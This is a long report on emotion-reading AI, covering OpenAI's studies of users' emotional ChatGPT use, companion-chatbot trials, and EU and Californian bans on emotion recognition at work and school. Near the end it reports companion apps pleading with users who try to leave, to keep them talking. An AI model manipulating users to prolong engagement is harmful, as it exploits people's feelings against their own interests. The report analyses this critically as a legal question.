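Researchers outside the companies have to pose as users, but OpenAI could examine the conversations themselves. Working with the MIT Media Lab, Phang and colleagues built 25 automated classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user's language suggests loneliness or whether the chatbot used a pet name. They ran these on more than three million ChatGPT conversations, mostly to compare heavy users of its voice mode with a random sample of voice users.

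Among about 6,000 heavy ChatGPT users, most triggered a typical classifier for emotional content in fewer than one conversation in a hundred, while a small number triggered it in more than half. Over the three months of the study, only a minority's use became more emotional, and the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had caused the change or something had happened in those people's lives. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of each group surveyed considered ChatGPT a friend.

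In this research, a developer read its own users' emotions at scale. OpenAI labelled conversations for loneliness, vulnerability and possible dependence, and linked the labels to internal user identifiers so that it could follow people over time. To limit the intrusion on privacy, no employee read the conversations, and the study kept only the labels. But OpenAI stored the labels in a dataset and did not show them in the chat window, so a user whom the software classified as lonely was in much the same position as the caller classified as angry.

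The labels could also be wrong. The team had checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, and treated the results as descriptive statistics rather than precise judgements about individual conversations. Such limited checking is reasonable for research on millions of conversations, but not for deciding how to treat one person.

OpenAI had good reason to run its classifiers, since nobody else could have found the small group of users whose use was heavily emotional. A company could use the same classifiers to direct those people to support, or to identify the customers who would find it hardest to leave. OpenAI published the classifiers' prompts, so outsiders can at least see which questions it asked.

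### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the same collaboration. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice), making nine groups of about 109 people.

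The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, after adjusting for time spent. The differences were tiny, at 0.03 or 0.04 points on a four-point loneliness scale and around 0.1 points on a five-point dependence scale. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned voice or topic on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. Articles that cite the trial as proof that voice chatbots protect or harm people rely on results the researchers no longer report.

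People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy use, and someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more and see friends less without either causing the other. The link was also fairly weak. The correlation between time spent with the chatbot and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences between people in how much their socialising changed.

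Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average over the trial. Neither change is strong evidence of the effect of using a chatbot, because every participant used one. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, holidays or the time of year could explain both.

In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, voice conversations triggered most of the emotional classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations did. But in the other project, where researchers assigned people to use voice or text, text conversations contained at least as much emotion as voice conversations. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, so studying only people's own choices can make it look as if voice draws out emotion.

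A later analysis, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found an effect that the original outcomes did not show. It compared whom people wanted to talk to about personal matters before and after a 28-day study with OpenAI, also with 981 participants. Only daily conversations about personal topics shifted their preferences towards AI and away from people. Because the researchers assigned the topics, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the results on heavy use.

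Shi and colleagues also ran experiments in which people chose to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then spent five minutes with whichever one the researchers assigned at random. People rated the AI's support as better than a person's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to it made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human. This suggests that use can lead to more use even among people who weren't looking for a companion. A preference for AI isn't harmful in itself, and may be sensible for someone whose friends are unkind.

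### Less lonely or more dependent

Other studies have found that companions reduce loneliness. In one that De Freitas himself worked on, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and feeling heard appeared to explain the benefit. ICT&health's *Social chatbots can alleviate loneliness and social anxiety* reports a study in which users who described their feelings and experiences in detail benefited more. The disclosure that feeds the loop may therefore also make a companion helpful. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two more studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

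These findings conflict less with the worrying ones than they seem to, because much depends on how long a study lasts. Someone who feels heard will probably report less loneliness that day, but a week-long study can't show whether that person will have stopped calling friends a year later.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion or playing word games. Any benefit from a new daily routine or from taking part in a study would have applied to both groups. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the study had 183 participants and that, four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.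 This counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. However, the researchers assigned participants to the companion or the games, so the trial probably included few of the people most drawn to companions.

Phang and colleagues expect any effects of ChatGPT to fall on a small group of users, whom a study of average users might miss. Averages can also hide the people at greatest risk in tests of accuracy.

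People can be less lonely and more dependent at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. If a study measured only loneliness or only dependence, that choice would determine whether it counted these people as a success or a failure.

The year-long survey by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to showing what happens to people who keep using a companion app. People who used Character.AI more intensively, disclosed more to it or treated it more as a companion were more likely to keep using it, and continued use was associated with lower wellbeing at the end of the year. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this association. The effects were very small. A user whose initial use was one standard deviation above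 average would have wellbeing about 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only twice, a year apart, and asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured final wellbeing. They therefore can't tell whether companions replaced friends or people turned to companions after losing touch with friends. Also, 63 per cent of the original participants did not return for the second survey, largely because they had left the recruitment website, and people with lower wellbeing were more likely to return. The researchers adjusted for these differences as far as they could.

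### When the companion changes

In 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app. Some users had built a romantic relationship around it, and Chavan and colleagues describe how they reported grief and betrayal like that of people who lose a human partner. *Irresponsible Counselors* summarises research by Laestadius and colleagues, which found similar feelings of loss when company policies or technical changes abruptly altered users' relationships with Replika. In that research, Replika came across as "too human and not human enough".

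A company may have good reasons to remove a sexual feature, and users have no obvious right to keep it, but the way Replika users lost it shows how little they could know about their companions. A human partner can also change suddenly, but there are usually signs, and the partner can explain a decision they took part in. Replika users could ask only the companion, which had no part in the company's decision. Even years of affectionate conversation with it gave them no evidence about what the company would do next.

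Afterwards, users could see that the replies were different, but not whether the company had altered the model, its instructions or a filter on its output. Researchers can't see much more. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for a year without knowing whether the company had changed its models or moderation rules during that time, so they couldn't rule out that such changes had affected their results.

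The problem extends beyond Replika and beyond sexual features. *CoMPASS* cites an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, which found that some members grieved when one version of a model replaced another. In the ChatGPT survey, heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when the model's voice or personality changed.

### Emotion reading or just warm conversation

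This research, like the trials of chatbots for emotional support, does not isolate the effect of inferring a user's emotions. The farewell messages did not depend on the user's mood. The four-week trial varied how expressive the chatbot's voice was, but did not compare a chatbot that could read emotion with one that couldn't. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.6 with the neutral one, but the revised analysis found no significant difference in harm. Zhang and colleagues measured how people used Character.AI but did not measure what the software inferred about them.

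*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared more and less empathetic versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot over six weeks. Participants tended to have better step counts with the empathetic version and trusted it more, although they didn't seem to consciously notice the difference. If that result holds up, users can't be relied on to report whether a chatbot's warmth affects them. The study was small, so losing 18 participants was a serious problem. It also tested the empathy the chatbot expressed, which doesn't require reading users' emotions accurately.

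A better experiment would give everyone an equally warm companion. For half the participants, the companion would respond to their own mood. For the other half, it would respond to a different participant's mood, so they would receive as much sympathy but at the wrong times. If only the first group became dependent, the companion's accurate reading of their moods would be the likely cause. If both groups did, warmth alone would be enough to cause dependence.

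Even this might not separate the two cleanly, because a model has to detect something of the user's mood to write fitting replies. Other parts of the loop are easier to change. A company can switch off memory, or stop rewarding replies that prolong conversations, without otherwise changing the model. All participants in the four-week trial had access to ChatGPT's memory. Phang and colleagues suggest that a future trial could require some people to personalise their chatbot and forbid others from doing so.

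## Bans on emotion recognition at work and in schools

The EU has banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since 2 February 2025, and a Californian ban covering workplaces takes effect in January 2027. People who dislike a companion app can delete it, but a call-centre agent can refuse her employer's voice-scoring software only by risking her job, and a pupil usually can't refuse at all.

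### What employers and schools have used

Software may monitor the phone company's human agents as well as its callers. *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of the Californian bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter from the labour federation that sponsored the bill. According to the letter, MetLife and Humana used software from Cogito, now part of Verint, to check that call-centre workers sounded happy and receptive, and supervisors then received a report on which workers had needed the most prompting. These are a campaigner's allegations, but the committee also cites press coverage of systems that prompt agents during a call to sound happier or more empathetic.

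Such coaching also affects callers. If software prompts every agent to sound sorry, callers can learn little more from a human agent's apology than from the voice assistant's.

In hiring, the best-known product came from HireVue, which sells software for recorded video interviews. HireVue used to score applicants partly on their facial movements, but announced in January 2021 that it had stopped. The company said facial analysis added little to what it could learn from applicants' language. No law had forced the change, and HireVue continued to score what applicants said.

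In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou, China, installed classroom cameras that scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds and sorted their expressions into categories such as happy, angry and afraid. Other products use headsets that record electrical activity in the brain. The Californian labour federation's letter quotes one maker, Emotiv, as telling employers that knowing a worker's "true mental and cognitive state" is the key to a better return on investment.

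It's hard to tell how common these tools are. The committee calls them increasingly common but gives no count, and it leaves open whether they work as advertised.

### How workers respond to being read

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers for *Emotion AI at Work*. The workers regarded emotion recognition by employers as a deep violation of privacy. The interviews suggested that workers might respond with more "emotional labour", the effort of producing the feelings or expressions a job demands. Someone who has to smile on calls with customers might also start smiling at the screen between calls, partly to get a good reading from the software and partly to hide their feelings from it.

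A larger survey, *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023), analysed written answers from 395 American adults. Some saw possible benefits, such as support for their wellbeing or less biased managers, but they described many more risks. They expected to either conform, by acting cheerful, for example, or refuse, perhaps by quitting. Most of this evidence is about what people think they would do, and neither study followed a workplace before and after an employer introduced such a system.

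If people do put on an act, monitoring will make the readings less accurate. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 workers are unhappy, and that its software flags 60 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the rest. It flags 120 unhappy workers and 80 others, so 60 per cent of the flags are right. If half of those 120 learn to hide their mood, it flags 60 unhappy workers and the same 80 others, so only 43 per cent of the flags are right. A test run before the workers knew about the system wouldn't detect this drop in accuracy. Hiding their mood would also be extra work for the workers, for no extra pay.

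### What the EU ban covers

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines for breaking the Act's prohibitions can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main guide to the Article is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle a disputed point. They list four conditions, and a practice is banned only if it meets all of them.

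The ban applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service for the specific purpose of recognizing emotions at work or in schools, or using it for that purpose. Both the provider that develops the software and the deployer that uses it can therefore break the law.

*The system infers emotions.* The European Commission includes systems that "identify" an emotion by matching a face or voice to a preprogrammed pattern, so rule-based products are covered as well as neural networks. It also reads "emotions" broadly, so a product that detects angry attitudes is covered too. But pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions, and detecting an expression doesn't count as inferring an emotion from it. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, as long as the software doesn't infer that they are happy.

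The ban applies at work and in education. A workplace can be an office, a shop, a car or a video call. The ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also protects job applicants, so an employer in the EU couldn't use a system that inferred emotions from candidates' faces. Education covers public and private institutions at every level, including online teaching and admissions tests.

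*The purpose is not medical or safety-related.* The Commission wants the exception for medical and safety purposes read narrowly, and its examples below show why.

The Article doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission also limits the ban to inferences from such data, to match the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Biometric data here include a person's face, voice, gait, heartbeat and typing rhythm, but not the meaning of what they type. An employer may not infer that a worker is angry from how hard she hits the keys, but the ban doesn't stop it from inferring this from what she writes in her emails.

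The ban leaves a large gap by covering voice but not words. In El-Tawil and colleagues' tests, words matched speakers' own reports of their emotions slightly better than voice did, so the ban may cover the weaker signal and miss the one office workers produce all day.

### Weak science and unequal power

Recital 44 in the Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that the systems are unreliable, because expressions of emotion vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. The second is that workers and students depend on the institutions that would be reading their emotions, and this imbalance of power means that intrusive or discriminatory readings could do them particular harm.

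If the systems became accurate, only some of these reasons would still apply. The Article sets no accuracy threshold, so it prohibits even a perfectly accurate system. Lawmakers concerned only about errors could have required products to pass an accuracy test instead.

The Guidelines' examples suggest that power matters more than accuracy. A call centre may use emotion recognition to help its staff practise, provided that the results don't reach the human resources department and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. The software is no more accurate during practice than at any other time, but nobody can use the results against the staff.

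The scientific reason is also hard to reconcile with the exceptions. A system that mistakes concentration for anger will make the same mistake in a chemical plant. Defenders of the Act could answer that a false alarm beside a dangerous machine does little harm compared with an accident, and that medical devices must meet separate requirements before a company can sell them.

One reasonable objection to the ban is that accurate software might protect a worker whose manager wrongly thinks she is sullen. Managers already guess at their employees' moods, and nobody tests or records those guesses. Some of Corvite's respondents hoped for a similar benefit. But the software would also reveal feelings that the worker had chosen to keep to herself, without showing whether they affected her work. For example, the hospital's monitor correctly detected that Prégent's surgeon was upset, but it did not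 show whether this affected her work.

So the argument from power would still hold if the technology improved, but it applies to many more people than the Act protects. A borrower who needs a loan may have less power in dealing with a bank than a skilled engineer has with an employer, yet the bank is allowed to infer the borrower's emotions from their voice, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems and to other law.

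### Where the Commission draws the line

Many of the European Commission's examples come in pairs that differ in one detail:

| Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks customers' anger by voice | It tracks its own agents' anger |
| Software detects that a driver is tired | Software looks for burnout or depression in staff |
| An exam system follows students' eyes to catch cheating | It also detects that they are anxious |
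| Someone learns a language at home with an app that reads emotion | A school requires its students to use the app |
| Software judges the tone of a written article | Software judges mood from the way someone types |
| Drama students use emotion recognition in a role-play that can't affect their marks | A school measures how interested its students are in a lesson |

The Commission reads the medical exception as covering therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, not general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. Excluding burnout detection may seem harsh, since an employer who looks for burnout could be trying to help. Software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions would qualify for the exception. Something like Superpower Glass, which gives its readings to the user, might therefore be lawful in an office.

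The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so a shop can't use it to catch staff who steal. An employer may measure stress or lapses of concentration when they would create a specific danger, such as when workers handle dangerous machinery or chemicals. Even then, the employer has to check whether a less intrusive method would work, and it can't reuse the data to judge performance. Member states may protect workers further, even by forbidding medical uses.

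It is unsettled whether the ban covers systems that infer intentions. The Act's general definition of an emotion recognition system includes inferring intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both interpret the ban as covering intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* questions this interpretation because Recital 44 doesn't mention intentions either. The answer would decide whether an employer could use workers' expressions on video calls to predict who is about to resign. A company could argue that it had predicted a decision without inferring any emotion.

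The ban's reach also depends on the word "biometric". Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that requirement, and the Commission treats the difference as deliberate. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a recital in the Act calls for interpreting the term in the light of the GDPR. If a court followed that recital strictly, a camera that measured frowns too crudely to tell one pupil from another could fall outside the ban. That would be an odd result, since a system can judge someone's mood and act on it without knowing who they are.

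### Four borderline cases

Software that a company buys to transcribe its video meetings might also score each speaker's enthusiasm from their voice. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether the ban covers systems for which emotion recognition is a secondary function. The Commission's examples suggest that it does, at least once the employer uses the scores. In those examples, an exam-monitoring system is banned if it also detects anxiety, and employers may not monitor the emotional tone of hybrid meetings, even to prevent conflict.

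The case is less clear if the employer switches the scores off. The employer is probably no longer using the system to infer emotions, but the vendor may still breach the ban, because a footnote in the Guidelines suggests that a capability to infer emotions can be enough when someone places a product on the market. Taken literally, the footnote might cover any modern voice model, since these models represent speakers' emotions internally even when no one asks for a score. The Act's definition sets a better limit because it refers to systems "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions. If the vendor calculated enthusiasm from the transcript alone, the tool would probably be lawful.

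A phone company is allowed to use software that detects anger in its callers' voices, but the same recordings contain its agents' voices. In discussing security systems that also scan staff, the European Commission accepts some incidental reading of employees' emotions if employees aren't the target, the deployer has safeguards and nobody suffers as a result. If the company ignores its agents' voices but ranks agents by how angry their callers sound, the ban seems not to apply, because the software infers no worker's emotions. An agent could still lose a bonus because of emotion recognition, even if her callers were angry about a billing error she didn't make.

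Burger King announced this year that it was introducing "Patty", an AI assistant in employees' headsets that can detect phrases associated with friendliness. According to HR Dive, the company described it as a coaching tool and not a way to track individuals. In the EU, counting how often staff say "thank you" would probably be lawful, because the software would be recognising words and not feelings. Software that judged friendliness from tone of voice would look much more like the detector of angry attitudes. A system that transcribes speech and infers warmth from the text falls between the two. The Guidelines exempt written text but don't directly address text transcribed from speech.

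An employer might give all staff wristbands that estimate anxiety and show the results only to the wearer. The main argument based on the employer's power over staff is weak here, as it is for the practice sessions that the Commission allows. But the Commission also rules out employers' devices that measure anxiety from stress levels, unless there is a specific danger. The safest reading is that the employer shouldn't issue the wristbands. The problem would be much smaller if a worker bought the same device privately and the employer never asked to see the results.

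### Enforcement and the Budapest Bank case

Regulators acted against emotion recognition at work before the AI Act existed. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about €650,000. The bank had used software to analyse recordings of customer service calls, partly to estimate how the speakers felt and decide which dissatisfied customers to call back.

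The authority found that the bank had broken several of the GDPR's main principles and obligations towards both customers and employees. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum highlights the authority's reasoning about employees. Because they are subordinate to the bank, the bank should have weighed its interests against theirs separately, instead of assuming that whatever justified analysing customers also justified analysing employees. The EU later gave a similar argument as the second reason for its ban.

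The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data under the GDPR, not as biometric data, and still found against the bank. Data protection law may therefore reach some practices that Article 5(1)(f) misses, including reading emotions from customers and perhaps from emails. But to apply it, a regulator has to examine a company's purposes, what it told people and how it balanced the interests involved. A ban is easier to apply once the regulator has established what the system does.

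The Forum's analysis discusses no penalty under Article 5(1)(f) and uses Budapest Bank as its example of enforcement. Without decisions under the Article, the line between lawful and unlawful products depends heavily on the Commission's non-binding examples. Many vendors could also be complying without leaving any record, since a vendor that removes a feature from its European product has no reason to announce it.

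### California's version

California's Assembly Bill 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect data from the nervous system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists it with other laws. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

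The text contains no start date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that Californian laws generally take effect on the following 1 January unless they specify otherwise. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027.

| | EU, Article 5(1)(f) | California, AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Covered | Not covered |
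| Job applicants | Covered, according to the Guidelines | Apparently not covered |
| Independent contractors | Covered, according to the Guidelines | Removed during drafting |
| Emotion inferred from text | Not covered, according to the Guidelines | Apparently covered |
| Medical exception | Yes, narrow | None stated |
| Safety exception | Yes, narrow | Disputed |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 per violation |

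The most important difference is that the state law, AB 1883, appears to go further than the EU's by covering text, the signal that companies can collect most cheaply. Its ban doesn't mention biometric data, and its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' "communications" other than by a person's direct observation. Software that scanned employees' emails for anger would therefore seem to be covered.

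The ban may even affect systems that read customers' emotions. It concerns tools used "on employees", but the emotions can be those of "an individual". An employee's lawyer might argue that the ban covers a system that records agents' calls to find angry customers, since it is used on the agents and reads an individual's emotions. An employer would reply that the AI is used on the customer. The employer's reading seems more natural, though the drafters could have avoided the question by writing "the employee" instead of "an individual".

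Accounts of the safety provision differ. HR Dive reported that the law would permit surveillance tools to ensure safety. Barnes & Thornburg read it as allowing tools for safety or other purposes only if they do neither of the things the ban forbids. The clause is badly worded. It allows an employer to use a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. If the final condition applies only to "otherwise", an employer could lawfully use a camera in a forklift to look for rage in the driver. If the condition also applies to safety tools, that use would be unlawful and the clause would do little more than restate the limits of the ban.

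The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) support both readings. An earlier version allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotion. Legislators deleted that condition, which suggests that they wanted a wider exception. But the official summary of one later version described safety as an exemption, and the summary of the final law doesn't. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave a clause without effect, which slightly favours the wider exception, but a cautious employer wouldn't rely on it.

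Other changes narrowed the law. An earlier version would have banned tools "capable of" recognising emotion, but the final text bans only using them for that purpose, so a Californian employer can keep the meeting tool if it leaves the mood scores switched off. The law also exempts some work on aircraft, defence and space products where federal rules or contracts reasonably require the surveillance.

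### What $500 buys

The law sets a penalty of up to $500 per violation but doesn't define what counts as one violation. For a call centre that reads the emotions of 200 agents on 250 working days, the maximum penalty would be $500 if the whole system counts as one violation, $100,000 if each agent counts once, and $25 million if each agent counts once per day. Barnes & Thornburg warn that the total could grow quickly under the broader ways of counting. Courts can also grant injunctions, and the law mentions punitive damages.

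The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor may enforce the law. Earlier versions also let workers sue for damages, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that Senate committee amendments removed that right. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) still described a right to sue after the final vote, which doesn't match the enacted text. However, one remaining sentence refers to penalties that "an employee" may recover, so the law isn't entirely clear on this point.

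Removing private lawsuits matters more because officials can't easily find violations themselves. Workers can't see what software infers about them, and AB 1883 doesn't require employers to disclose it. An agent who receives a poor review may never learn that it began with a score for her voice. The Commissioner can investigate, but usually somebody has to provide a reason to start. The engineers and supervisors who see the dashboard may be best placed to do so.

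### Employers' objections

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out employers' objections to the version of the bill it considered in April 2026. Business groups including TechNet and the California Grocers Association listed uses they considered legitimate, such as detecting shouting or calls for help, spotting unsafe driving, and flagging inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Cities and counties feared a court might interpret the bill as banning security cameras, identity badges or chat software, which all routinely collect data about workers.

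Most of the second objection concerned three provisions that legislators later removed. The April version of the bill also restricted facial recognition, inferences from the way people walk, and inferences about whether workers were doing something the law protects, such as organising a union. Employers had a fair point about the last of these, because an ordinary camera records a picket line even if nobody intends it to. The Farm Bureau's later complaint that the bill severely restrained productivity monitoring is hard to reconcile with the final text, which restricts such monitoring only when it uses AI to infer emotions or collects neural data.

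The objection about shouting is also weaker than it looks, because a system can detect a loud voice or the word "help" without classifying anyone as angry or afraid. The EU's rules draw this distinction explicitly, and a Californian court could draw it from the words "emotional state". The advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the committee that other methods could do everything on the employers' list equally well, but that is probably too strong. A system that looked for signs of panic might occasionally detect an emergency that a loudness detector missed, and lawmakers would have to justify losing that benefit.

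Employers could also argue that a ban prevents them from helping workers who are struggling. But if few workers were distressed, most of a detector's alarms would be false, as in the earlier example of distressed callers. Employers would have many awkward conversations with people who were fine, and those who were struggling might fear for their jobs if they admitted it. Employers could instead offer confidential counselling, which needs no emotion recognition and lets workers decide when to disclose a problem.

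Business groups also won the exclusion of independent contractors, arguing that a contract for a specific job differs from employment. This weakens the law where workers may need it most. A self-employed driver or freelance call handler can depend on one company's software as much as any employee does, but with fewer legal protections if its output is used against them.

California's consumer privacy law already gives employees of larger private companies some rights to see and delete their data. Annette Bernhardt, of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, therefore overstated things a little when she said in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) that there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring at work. But a right to see data helps only employees who know to ask, and it doesn't stop an employer from collecting the data. The privacy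 law also doesn't apply to public employers, which AB 1883 covers.

Unions had hoped for more from AB 1883. Their letter to the committee said that Perceptyx, a company that analyses employee surveys and other information, had claimed it could build a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to organise. The EU ban wouldn't cover an index built from survey answers, because those aren't biometric data. AB 1883 does cover text, but a company could say that it was predicting how people would vote rather than how they felt. The deleted provision on protected activity would have addressed that argument.

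## Safeguards outside work and school

The bans on reading workers' and pupils' emotions don't protect a customer calling about a wrong bill or someone talking to a companion app. Other safeguards might, and they address different parts of the asymmetry between these systems and their users. A notice tells people that a system is reading their emotions, and a display or a right of access lets them see what it inferred. Limits on use stop companies from acting on those inferences in certain ways. A few measures prevent emotion reading or confine it to the user's own device. Lawmakers have mostly chosen notices and limits on use.

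### Knowing that a system is reading you

Article 50(3) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. A phone company in the EU that scores callers' voices for anger must now tell them by the time the scoring begins. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty also covers software that analyses recordings afterwards. Systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime are exempt. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

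The nonbinding Guidelines let companies give the notice in writing, by icon or aloud. In one of their examples, a pop-up in the middle of the screen tells players before a computer game starts that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The notice doesn't have to give a reason, so players may not learn from it whether the studio uses the readings to fix a dull level or to decide when to offer them extra lives. Data protection law may still require the company to disclose its purposes, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out in *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*. The European Commission adds that notice doesn't make an unlawful use lawful.

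Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives another example, a wearable that infers mood, where it is harder to say who has to inform whom. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for purely personal purposes, so the wearer has no duty to inform anyone. If the manufacturer analyses the data on its own servers, it is probably a deployer and has to inform the wearer, who presumably knew about the mood tracking when buying the device. A notice would be more useful to other people whose emotions a device reads. But Article 50(3) doesn't require someone who wears emotion-reading glasses for personal use to tell their friends at dinner, so Prégent's apology with a readout could happen without any warning.

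The notice duty in Article 50(3) also covers only inference from biometric data, so it doesn't apply to a text-based companion app, even though the app may gather far more information about a user's feelings than a camera would. Article 50(1) requires the app's provider to make sure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Neither provision requires the provider to tell them that the app tracks their mood.

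The Act's definition applies less clearly to voice assistants. It requires that a system have the purpose of inferring emotions, as a dedicated anger detector plainly does. A phone company that rents a general voice model could argue that the model's purpose is conversation and that its softer replies to upset callers are incidental. That argument is weaker when the developer advertises how the model responds to frustration, as Google and OpenAI have done.

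### Whether notices change behaviour

Research gives little reason to expect much from privacy notices. In 2014 Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen reported that only one or two in every thousand shoppers on the websites of 90 software companies opened the licence agreement. A pop-up is much harder to miss, but shorter notices may not help much either. In 2016 Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested simplified privacy notices on people about to answer questions about their sexual behaviour, and found that the simplification had little effect on what people understood or were willing to disclose.

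Neither study tested a notice about emotion recognition. People might react more strongly to "we analyse your voice for anger" than to a paragraph about data sharing. But most of the chatbot users Cao and colleagues interviewed already knew that the empathy was simulated, and they confided in the chatbot anyway.

A notice might also change behaviour in ways regulators didn't intend. If callers learn that the software transfers angry people to a human agent, some will shout to get transferred. This would make the readings less accurate, though it might get some callers' billing errors corrected sooner.

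Notices can also influence companies, even if callers ignore them. A phone company that has to announce its anger detector may decide that the detector isn't worth the complaints. Journalists and regulators can find out which companies use these systems by calling them and listening for the notice. Companies could test how much the wording matters by randomly assigning callers to a bare notice or one that also includes the system's purpose, then comparing how many in each group hang up or ask for a human.

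### The delay to the high-risk rules

Outside workplaces and schools, the AI Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list several examples, including call-centre software that decides from a customer's voice when to transfer them to a human, and a smart watch that infers its wearer's mood, even if nobody else sees the result. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document how the systems work, design them for human oversight and ensure appropriate accuracy.

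Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the notice duty, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and notes that most of the transparency duties kept their original date. For the 16 months in between, the phone company must tell callers about its anger detector, but the detector doesn't have to meet the AI Act's accuracy requirements. Data protection law still applies, as it did to Budapest Bank before the Act existed.

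The delay may last longer for some products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market before the new date will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and change as little as possible. An old face classifier that nobody has updated could escape the rules, while a better version released in 2028 would have to meet them.

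According to the draft, language-based companion apps are not specifically classified as high-risk, but one intended to recognise emotions from voice or video calls might be. A company that dropped voice calls and kept text chat could avoid the high-risk rules and still learn a good deal about users' feelings.

### When influence becomes unlawful

Two other prohibitions in the AI Act have applied since February 2025 and don't require biometric data, so they could reach a text-only companion. Article 5(1)(a) concerns subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To show that an app broke it by pleading with users who were trying to leave, a regulator would have to establish that:

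- the app used such a technique;
- the technique materially distorted people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they made a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The experiments on farewells provide some evidence for the first three. But the most effective tactic kept people talking for only 82 seconds longer on average than a neutral goodbye, which is not significant harm. A regulator would have to show that the effect built up over months, perhaps through lost sleep or money, and the average effects in the year-long survey of Character.AI users were probably too small to show this. A single grave case might be easier to prove, such as an app that persuaded a suicidal user to keep talking to it instead of calling for help.

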